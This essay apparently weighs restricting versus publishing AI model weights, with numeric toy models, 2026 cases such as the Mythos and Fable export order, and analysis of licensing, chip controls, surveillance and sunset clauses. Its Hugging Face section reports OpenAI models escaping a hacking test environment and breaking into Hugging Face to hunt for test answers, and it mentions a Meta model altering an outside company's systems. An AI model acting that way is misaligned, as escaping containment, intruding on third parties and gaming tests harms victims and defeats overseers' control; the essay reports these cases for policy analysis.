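In the AI example, restricting the tool was worth 8 and releasing it was worth 6. Let *r* be the chance that restriction leads to a permanent loss of 60, for instance because those who hold the tool use it to seize power. This could happen whether or not the tool would have been dangerous in public hands. Restriction is then worth 8 − 60*r*, so release is better once *r* exceeds about 3.3%.

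A 3.3% chance of losing 60 can outweigh a 20% chance of losing the same amount because people also give up 10 by waiting, which leaves restriction only 2 ahead before the 3.3% risk is counted. If they gave up only 1, *r* would have to exceed 18% to change the decision. In the earlier notation, with *C* as the size of the permanent loss, restriction is better when *pL* − *b* exceeds *rC*.

The comparison is harder when the losses are larger and less likely. Suppose both losses are 600 instead of 60, and the chance of the tool being dangerous is 2% instead of 20%. Release is now better once *r* exceeds one in three hundred, or about 0.33%. A government would have to decide whether the chance of a disastrous concentration of power was above or below that threshold, and whether 2% was the right figure for the tool. It has no record of similar events from which to estimate either number. The irreversibility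 argument, which treats only release as permanent, avoids this problem only if restriction can't also cause permanent harm.

The danger also grows with the length of the restriction. If exclusive access has a 1% chance each year of causing the loss of 60, and the other figures in the original example stay the same, restriction loses its advantage during the fourth year. Over six months, the chance would be only about 0.5%. The danger is therefore a stronger objection to indefinite exclusion than to the limited delay that Toner favours.

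Only the risk that restriction adds should count towards *r*. A company that publishes one model still has its newer models, its staff and its chips. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if the system were as efficient as a human brain. Somebody who downloaded the weights would have the same model but could run far fewer copies. If the chance of a seizure of power were 5% with restriction and 4% with release, *r* would be 1%, and restriction would still be better.

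Estimates of the harm from release tend to omit this risk. Commey's model, for example, includes one-time losses from controlled access, such as political capture, but their baseline value is zero.

### Control over Mythos and Fable

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how a handful of companies and officials determined who could use two of the most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model but passed risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users when this happened, except when it suspected them of distillation. AI researchers objected to the hidden downgrades, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made them visible.

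On 12 June, Amazon warned senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew both products entirely.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the US government had recently clashed with Anthropic over the military use of its models. The dispute made it hard for outsiders to know whether officials were managing a danger or disciplining a company. Foreign users also learned that the United States could cut off their access at will, which may encourage them to adopt Chinese models.

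These events are better evidence that control is concentrated than that it is permanent. Complaints from researchers led Anthropic to change its policy within two days, and by August the company was offering business customers a limited service based on the newer Mythos 5. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its article was also written to argue the opposing case, as part of a series meant to challenge prevailing assumptions.

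Anthropic's capability may not have stayed exclusive for long. Bruce Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, on his blog Schneier on Security, cites AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, had comparable ability. Schneier adds that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He suspects that Anthropic kept Mythos back partly because it was so expensive to run.

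If rivals can match a withheld model within months, restriction protects people only briefly, but the model's owner also has little time to exploit its lead. In the AI example, a high chance of a substitute, *q*, will usually mean a low chance of permanent concentration, *r*. A critic who says restriction is pointless because everyone will soon have the same model can't easily also claim that the model's owner will dominate for years.

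### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told it to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and accessed internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of hacking ability, for which it had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models had got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, but that a research model it had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

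As described earlier, commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face's investigators ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left their systems. The Record quoted the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the commercial models' safeguards had blocked its own work.

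The incident supports the concentration argument in some ways. Only OpenAI had the model most responsible for the damage, and the victim could not examine it. The public also relied on OpenAI to explain what had happened. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's first statement was vague about the unreleased model, which the company identified a week later as an internal prototype. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

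But OpenAI did not use its advantage to dominate anyone. The attack was an accident, and the company disclosed it and deactivated the research model. Publishing the model would not have made anyone safer from it, because people could have run it without safeguards and nobody could have shut down every copy.

The investigators also managed with an open model, GLM-5.2, that was several months behind the frontier. Their experience is a reason to keep some capable open models available, but not necessarily to publish the most dangerous ones. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has a commercial interest in them, said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted services.

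OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models for security work. Joining earlier might have prevented some of the refusals, but Hugging Face would then have sent evidence of the attack to the company whose models had carried it out, before anyone knew those models were responsible. A victim that doesn't yet know who attacked it has good reason to want a model that no suspect controls.

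### Many attackers or a few holders

Supporters of restriction can reply that wide release puts offensive capability in more hands. Suppose, to use invented figures, that five organisations have a dangerous tool and each has a 1% chance per year of using it for a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about 4.9%. If a million people have the tool and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attacking, the yearly chance of at least one attack is about 63%.

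Wide access also helps defenders. If they stopped 95% of the attacks by the million users, the chance of a successful one would drop to about 4.9%, the same as with five holders. Defenders might come close to that in software, where one patch can protect everyone who installs it. An engineered disease would be harder to stop, because people can't download vaccines or protective equipment. A government or leading company could also probably do more lasting damage than an individual with the same model.

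Another reply is that a few known holders are easier to watch and hold liable. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, explains in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that with open weights, one organisation may train the model, another distribute it, a third modify it and a fourth connect it to sensitive data, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

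Buytaert supports open weights, but he considers irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting them. He would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He also warns that a rule only the largest companies can satisfy may protect them from competition without making people safer. Rules meant to make the holders of powerful models accountable could then leave even fewer holders.

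The Hugging Face intrusion shows both the advantage and the difficulty of relying on a few holders. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after models in the hacking test had reached the public internet. Other models had already got online during training in May, and OpenAI later acknowledged that earlier signs could have prompted a faster response. Once it understood the problem, it could shut down the research model, which no developer can do with published weights. It also brought in outside experts, but only after the harm had occurred. Forethought wants companies to give independent auditors and legislators from all major parties regular information about their internal models, and to protect employees who report abuse.

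Developers can also reduce exclusion by admitting more people without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did when it expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. The hosted trial considered earlier was worth 12 if it was certain to show whether the tool was safe. *r* would have to exceed 10% for immediate release to be better than such a trial, but only 3.3% for it to be better than full restriction. Wider access might also lower *r* itself, because more people could defend themselves and notice abuse.

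Vetted users still depend on whoever vets them, as Anthropic's customers found when the company withdrew Mythos and Fable in June. They also usually can't retrain a model or study its weights, so vetted access doesn't fully answer Howard or Brooks. A developer could allow more thorough inspection by giving the weights to several independent auditors under strict security, but each extra copy would also need protection from theft.

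### Evidence that would help decide

Whether restriction concentrates offensive capability probably depends most on how far ahead the leading companies are. Recent estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, which leaves little time for anyone to shut out competitors in the way Forethought describes. A widening gap would strengthen the concentration argument. But those estimates compare models that researchers can test, and a company may have a much better model privately. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's research model, for example, because it broke into another company's systems.

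Security researchers could also study whether access to a new model reduces or increases successful attacks. After a release such as GLM-5.3, they could compare how quickly organisations with and without access to similar tools repaired their software, and how often attackers broke in. Restriction would be harder to defend if small organisations became safer after the release, but the case for selected access would be stronger if most of them couldn't use the model while criminals could.

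Evidence about how much computing power outsiders need to check or resist what a leading company can do would also help. If a few hundred rented chips are enough, publishing model weights would spread power widely. If the company's advantage comes from running millions of copies at once, publication would reduce it much less, and governments would need to know how much computing power each company gives its internal models and who can direct them.

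## Whether enforcement can be undone

A government can repeal a limit on AI in a day, but some of what it built to enforce the limit may remain. Licensing needs officials and files, chip controls may need tracking hardware, and a ban on private copies would need a way to find out what people run at home. If these outlast the limit and do serious harm, premise 6 of the irreversibility argument is false even if nobody misuses the restricted tool.

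How much remains depends mostly on how far enforcement has to reach.

| Level of enforcement | What it requires | What could remain after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses to publish | A company decision | Almost nothing |
| Licensing of releases | An agency, tests and thresholds | Staff, confidential files and precedents |
| Duties on sites that host weights | Takedowns and perhaps identity checks | Blocklists and records of who downloaded what |
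| Control of chips | Export licences, inspections and perhaps tracking devices | Devices inside working chips, and new foreign suppliers |
| Monitoring of private computing | Surveillance of what people run | Data, equipment and police powers |
| A global regime | A body that can coerce states | All of the above, with no outside power to remove it |

### Licensing without a law

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can easily reverse that decision by releasing them, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2. A licensing rule may be harder to undo because it needs people to set thresholds, test models and hear appeals, and those people may defend the system when others want to end it.

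In 2026 the United States acquired what Dean Ball called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" without passing a law to create it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos with no specific legal authority and no fixed thresholds. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so would have damaged its already poor relationship with the White House.

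In early June the White House chose a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and said it was not imposing mandatory licensing. Ten days later it used export-control law to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

The likely legal mechanism, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can send one to a company to impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual draft rule and public comments. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and shut off both models for everyone within hours. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter became public only when Bloomberg published it four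 days later.

The government lifted the order itself after several weeks, according to the think tank CEPA, which thinks it had mainly hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. But the loss of trust in American providers that Lawfare describes outlasted the order, and officials now know that one letter can shut down a leading model worldwide. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Legislators would also find it hard to repeal an unpublished framework.

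In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest a way to judge such measures. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary" if it responds to harms that are only anticipated, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be.

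Officials issued the June order in response to a way around Fable's safeguards rather than an attack, and it burdened Anthropic and its customers rather than hackers. No legislature had voted for it. A licensing law passed by Congress would also be precautionary and burden developers, but voters would know who had approved it and what it said.

### What American law allows

Export law is awkward to apply to AI models. Rozenshtein thinks it fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But when customers use a hosted model, the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. It is doubtful that remote use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate.

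The law could, by contrast, treat published weights as an export, but nobody can control the file once it is public. The AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, excluded published weights. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For open weights, controls have to apply before publication.

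Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Paradis took the opposite view in a 2024 essay on Lawfare, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection. Under that standard, the government must show a compelling reason for a restriction and restrict no more than necessary.

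Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* supports Rozenshtein's conclusion, arguing that a limit on sharing dangerous weights concerns what the weights do, not what they express. Courts have upheld similar limits on source code. In 2001, for instance, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unscrambling DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

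Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, which held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the ban is justified. An AI licensing system that followed *Freedman* would need published standards, a short deadline for decisions, and a prompt hearing before a judge.

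These protections would make a licensing scheme easier to undo, because each refusal would lapse unless the government defended it. They also conflict with the strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a regulator who must prove danger will usually lose. The regulator could block a release after bad test results, but couldn't easily block one on the grounds of uncertainty alone.

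A series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026). That should reassure people who fear a permanent licensing agency. But if officials can't easily make formal rules, they may rely more on private requests and secret letters, which are harder to challenge than formal rules.

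### Websites and chips

A government that forbids a release must also deal with models that somebody publishes anyway. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) argues that mandatory safety reviews will be ineffective unless the government bans models that fail, and that a ban could apply to Hugging Face and cloud companies. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) discusses proposals to make hosts liable for Chinese open models.

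The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, makes the usual objection that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. This objection is strongest for small models. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs hardware that most people have to rent, so a legal duty on cloud companies could keep many people from running it even if they had the weights. Criminals could still run it if they owned enough chips or rented them from a foreign company. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban could work and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

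Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities. This would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Identity checks would also create records of who downloaded which model, and these, like published weights, would be hard to erase. If the government later repealed the rule, it could order companies to delete the records, but it would struggle to prove that no agency, contractor or hacker had kept a copy.

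Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Controls on them have also grown the most steadily. According to AI Central, the Biden administration tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips every year after introducing them, and negotiated parallel controls with Japan and the Netherlands. After the Trump administration relaxed some of them, members of Congress responded in March 2026 with a bill proposing to embed tracking technology in chips.

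A government can end an export licence requirement immediately, but a tracking device stays in a chip until somebody disables it or scraps the chip. A device that reports only which country the chip is in, and that the owner can switch off after repeal, is of little further use to the government. One that could also report what the chip is computing, or shut it down remotely, would tempt later governments to find new uses for it.

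Schiffer judged in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (August 2026) that controls on chipmaking equipment still bought time but that export controls could not stop open models from spreading.

### When the bottleneck gives way

Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why AI controls would keep expanding while nuclear controls did not. Nuclear controls have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They have been at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Once governments had built the system, they didn't have to rebuild it every few years.

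The main techniques for building AI are widely known, so Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck. They expect chip controls to keep dangerous capabilities scarce for a few months at most. To keep them scarce for longer, a government would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit hosted access too. It would then face the same demand for restrictions with the next dual-use technology, and its power over what people may build and publish would permanently expand. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

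The contrast is somewhat overstated, because training a leading model still takes a very large number of advanced chips, though copying an older one does not. The history Kapoor and Narayanan cite is also mixed. American officials gave up most of their limits on encryption, partly because of court rulings, but the surveillance that grew in response to dynamite terrorism helped create a lasting role for the FBI.

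They accept that restricting advanced systems may help in the short run, and they consider voluntary tests before release a mild intervention that could give defenders time. Their main proposal is to spend more on resilience, such as security testing for schools and hospitals. They admit that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government has found difficult, while an executive order needs only one signature. An administration may choose the more intrusive measure because it is easier to adopt.

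Matthew Barnett takes the same reasoning to its conclusion in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Based on one estimate of the brain's computing power, he thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about a decade.

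Better algorithms reduce the price further. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision fell by half about every nine months. At that rate, it falls to one sixteenth in three years, so a $1 million training run would cost about $62,500 even without better hardware. The estimate is uncertain and comes from a single field, but even much slower progress would eventually make such a run affordable for small groups.

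Barnett concludes that governments would plausibly need a global police state to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. They would have to monitor private computers and suppress research papers that most people now regard as free speech. Every country would also have a strong reason to defect, because AI could make it enormously rich. He points out that governments haven't managed to eliminate tax havens, even though the rewards for defecting are much smaller there. Governments enforcing the pause might have to go to war with any country that refused to join.

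Barnett expects the damage to outlast the pause. Distrust and corruption could persist, just as people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the West decades after reunification. The German comparison is weak evidence, because easterners also lived through mass unemployment in the 1990s. But his more general point, that institutions shape people who then outlive them, doesn't depend on this example.

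The AI researcher Nora Belrose stated the objection more strongly in 2023. She thought a global pause was unlikely to be achieved, and that any bodies able to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe comparable to human extinction. An ordinary dictatorship can fall to a foreign army or fail in competition with freer countries, but a world government with total surveillance would have no foreign rivals.

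Belrose gave no probability and referred readers to Barnett for the details. Both were also writing about a pause on AI development. Stopping a few large companies from publishing weights for six months does not require a police state. Their argument applies to limits on publication only if governments try to keep a fixed level of AI capability from everyone for many years, which, as Toner argues, means controlling more and more people.

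### The case for more surveillance

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear explosions had not required rare materials and anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Some people would have done it, and cities could not have survived for long.

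The hypothesis is that technological development, if it continues, will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose destruction.

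Bostrom considers restricting the technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough in general. That leaves much stronger preventive policing and global governance. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around the neck. Software analyses the recordings, and "freedom officers" check anything suspicious and can send police or a drone.

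Barnett quotes this passage as a warning, and Bostrom probably meant readers to find it disturbing, judging by the names he uses. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the system now. He discusses how a government could abuse it and warns that even an unused system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need.

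Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thinks the evidence falls far short of showing that. The two disagree less about surveillance than about whether a black ball is near. Neither argument justifies such a system for a tool whose dangers are merely unknown.

### Does the objection reach a developer's own choice?

Supporters of restriction can reply that the tyranny objection applies only to the upper levels of enforcement. Anthropic, for example, didn't need to monitor anyone's computer to keep the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private. The reply is correct, so the objection gives developers no reason to publish model weights.

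One developer's restraint protects people only until somebody else publishes a substitute, which has recently taken months. Anyone who wants a longer delay has to restrict other developers too, then hosts, then users. Narrower restrictions, such as one developer's decision not to release, are easy to undo partly because they control so little.

The AI example can show what a government gains and risks by moving up a level. Let *q* again be the chance that somebody else publishes an equally dangerous tool, and let *g* be the chance that the enforcement powers lead to a permanent loss of 60. Restriction is then worth 8 − 12*q* − 60*g*. The chances in this table are invented.

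| Policy | *q* | *g* | Value in the original example | If a dangerous tool costs 600 | If tool and tyranny each cost 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | n/a | n/a | 6 | −102 | −102 |
| One developer's restraint | 50% | 0% | 2 | −52 | −52 |
| Licensing and duties on hosts | 20% | 0.5% | 5.3 | −16.3 | −19 |
| The same, with chip controls | 8% | 1% | 6.4 | −2.2 | −7.6 |
| Global monitoring | 1% | 5% | 4.9 | 3.8 | −23.2 |

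With the original losses, a stricter policy is worthwhile only if it lowers *q* by at least five percentage points for each point it adds to *g*. In this example, chip controls meet that requirement but global monitoring doesn't. In Bostrom's case, where the tool could do ten times as much harm, a reduction of half a point is enough, and global monitoring becomes the best policy. If permanent tyranny is also ten times worse, the requirement returns to five points and global monitoring is no longer the best policy, as Belrose would expect. Nobody has measured *q* or *g* for any of these policies, but a supporter of stricter enforcement should be able to explain why *q* would fall by enough.

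Like a world government, national governments could lower *q*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the United States seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies and that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese approach under which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Two governments acting separately could therefore cover most of the leading developers without monitoring private computers. Each could also keep its controls for commercial or political reasons after the danger had passed.

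### Sunset clauses, courts and narrow powers

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. People who want to keep the law have to win a vote instead of relying on inaction. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, is a discouraging precedent. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, and agencies had been using them for more than 18 years when they lapsed in March 2020.

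An expiry date can also end a restriction that is still needed. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress let its ten-year term run out, not because anyone had shown that the weapons were safe. If a limit on publishing dangerous weights lapsed in this way, even briefly, renewal could come too late to stop their release. Sunset clauses therefore suit enforcement powers, such as access to download records, better than they suit the limit on publication. They also don't remove the data or devices used for enforcement unless the law requires officials to delete or disable them.

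Courts can end an unlawful restriction even when the government wants to keep it, but they are slow compared with AI development. Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a case that began on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "all lawful uses" on classified data. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic promptly sued, and a California district court ruled in its favour on 27 August. The case took six months to reach that ruling, twice as long as a newer open model took to overtake GLM-5.2.

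The ruling is still evidence that a company can challenge the government and win, though a small research group probably couldn't afford a similar lawsuit. But in *The Once and Future Fable 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects officials to work around, override or ignore rulings on AI that they find unacceptable. If he is right, judicial review would fail in the cases that matter most to Belrose and Barnett, where a government is determined to keep its powers.

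The remaining remedy is to grant fewer powers from the start. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for frontier AI. He notes that days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism. An agency that can only read test results and refuse a release keeps no download records and has no tracking devices it could misuse.

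An enforcement agency's powers are hard to keep narrow as the technology changes. If a law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, better algorithms will let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer. Legislators can then lower the threshold, which brings smaller companies and university laboratories under the agency's authority, or keep it and let the law cover less of the danger each year. Keeping the threshold leaves enforcement easy to undo, but means accepting that the dangerous capability will spread.

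## Rules that try to keep both choices open

If publishing a model is hard to undo and enforcing a ban may be too, a government might look for a rule that commits it to neither. Writers on AI policy often call this flexibility a "real option", named after the financial options described earlier. They agree that it is valuable but use it to defend very different policies.

### Four policies from the same reasoning

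Gibson and Tang, of Harvard Kennedy School, use real options to argue for restricting AI now and relaxing the rules later. They think policymakers should be cautious because AI might do near-existential harm, which standard cost-benefit analysis handles badly. Governments would then monitor the results and be willing to expand, revise or abandon their rules. This keeps open the choice to release a tool, but people go without its benefits in the meantime. The policy fails if officials never reopen the decision, or if a rival publishes a substitute first.

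OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed roughly this sequence in 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI had planned an open launch but first released the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. The limit ended quickly, but OpenAI was pressing for it to end and could still withdraw the hosted model afterwards.

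In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Will Rinehart (2025) applies the idea to AI laws instead. He argues that a regulator who waits can still act once problems are clear, while a hasty rule may get governance wrong. He adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, because the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He admits that the regulator's option to act later leaves companies uncertain about which rules they will face.

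Rinehart's approach keeps open the choice of which law to pass, but a legislature that finds the right rule in two years can't apply it to weights that people have already downloaded. For existential risks, Rinehart says that "detection is more important than prevention". Detection may be enough for a hosted model, but not for open weights. However, his main target was rushed state legislation, and he thought rules for speculative risks belonged at the federal level.

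Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), want governments to permit AI development now while building the power to restrict it. They don't trust the market alone, because competition can lead companies to neglect safety. They also reject the precautionary principle, because they think it could drive development abroad and gives little guidance about what to regulate. They propose reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing between allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before deployment.

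Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but to place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for the mandatory testing they include, which could delay a launch.

The argument for permitting AI by default rests on five stated assumptions, including that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years and that capable institutions take a long time to build. Another is that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, which is why permission is the default. Someone who thought the risks were larger could accept the other four and want governments to restrict AI while building those institutions.

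In a shorter statement of the proposal, Bullock (2026) accepts that people confident in restriction may reasonably think the proposal doesn't go far enough. He also expects libertarians to object that it gives the government new powers and trusts agencies not to imagine reasons to use them, and he can't promise that nobody will abuse those powers.

The government might also fail to build the capacity these rules require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one proposed federal framework, warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with new models. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. A reader who commented on his article thought that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June, which ended the Federal Trade Commission's political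 independence, would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that governments may entirely lose the ability to restrain AI. This could happen if advanced hardware spreads, better algorithms let developers do more with it, or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Because people may not recognise the point of no return, he recommends acting soon, through measures that impose relatively small burdens today and would let governments restrain development later.

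The two Barnetts reason from some of the same trends. Matthew Barnett infers that a long pause would need increasingly intrusive enforcement, while Peter Barnett concludes that governments should secure the means of control before they lose the chance. Both could be correct. The weakness in Peter Barnett's argument is that it gives no way to tell when action would be premature, because if nobody can see the point of no return, any year might be the last chance to act. Measures that impose little burden at first could also expand, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

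His warning is also a problem for Winter and Bullock. If a government permits every release while it builds an agency, one of those releases may leave the agency with nothing it can control.

| Policy | Choice it keeps open | Cost now | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now and relax later (Gibson and Tang) | Releasing the tool | Benefits that people go without | Officials never relax the limit, or a rival publishes first |
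| Delay AI laws (Rinehart) | Which law to pass | Uncertainty for firms, and harm that existing law doesn't prevent | A developer publishes a dangerous model before the law exists |
| Permit now and build the power to restrict (Winter and Bullock) | Regulating later models | Public money, and some reporting and testing | The agency is weak, late or abusive |
| Secure the means of restraint early (Peter Barnett) | Restraining AI development later | Relatively little, in Barnett's view | Governments act too soon, or keep powers they don't need |

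Uncertainty is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to undo, and these writers disagree about which step that is. Rinehart worries about getting stuck with a bad law, while Peter Barnett worries about a world in which no law would work. Calculating option value can't settle that disagreement, because anyone doing the calculation must first decide what is irreversible and how bad it would be.

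The AI example shows why timing matters so much to Winter and Bullock's proposal. Waiting for the test results was worth 2 more than immediate release, so an agency that can require the wait adds 2 for each such tool. The agency adds nothing for tools that developers publish before it is ready. If they published one every six months, an agency that took 18 months to set up would miss about three, for a total loss of 6. Permitting now therefore loses little if dangerous tools are years away, but a lot if they are already arriving.

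### Rules for a single release

The US government once adopted something close to Winter and Bullock's approach for open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting them for the time being, because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against set indicators, and prepare to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to weights.

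The NTIA wrote its report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, along with its reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. CAISI still tests prominent open-weight models, so part of the monitoring has survived, but the government has done less to prepare to act. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, reported in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that the administration's new voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models.

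MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the same testing. If release is irreversible, the exemption covers the wrong models, because officials would review models that a provider can still withdraw and skip models that nobody can withdraw.

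The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers of access instead of a single decision to publish or withhold a model. In *Beyond the Binary*, its researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

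Some tiers of access are easier to reverse than others. A developer can close a sandbox, but it can't be sure of retrieving model weights from every researcher approved to download them. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Verified downloads therefore keep the developer's choice open only while every recipient protects the weights.

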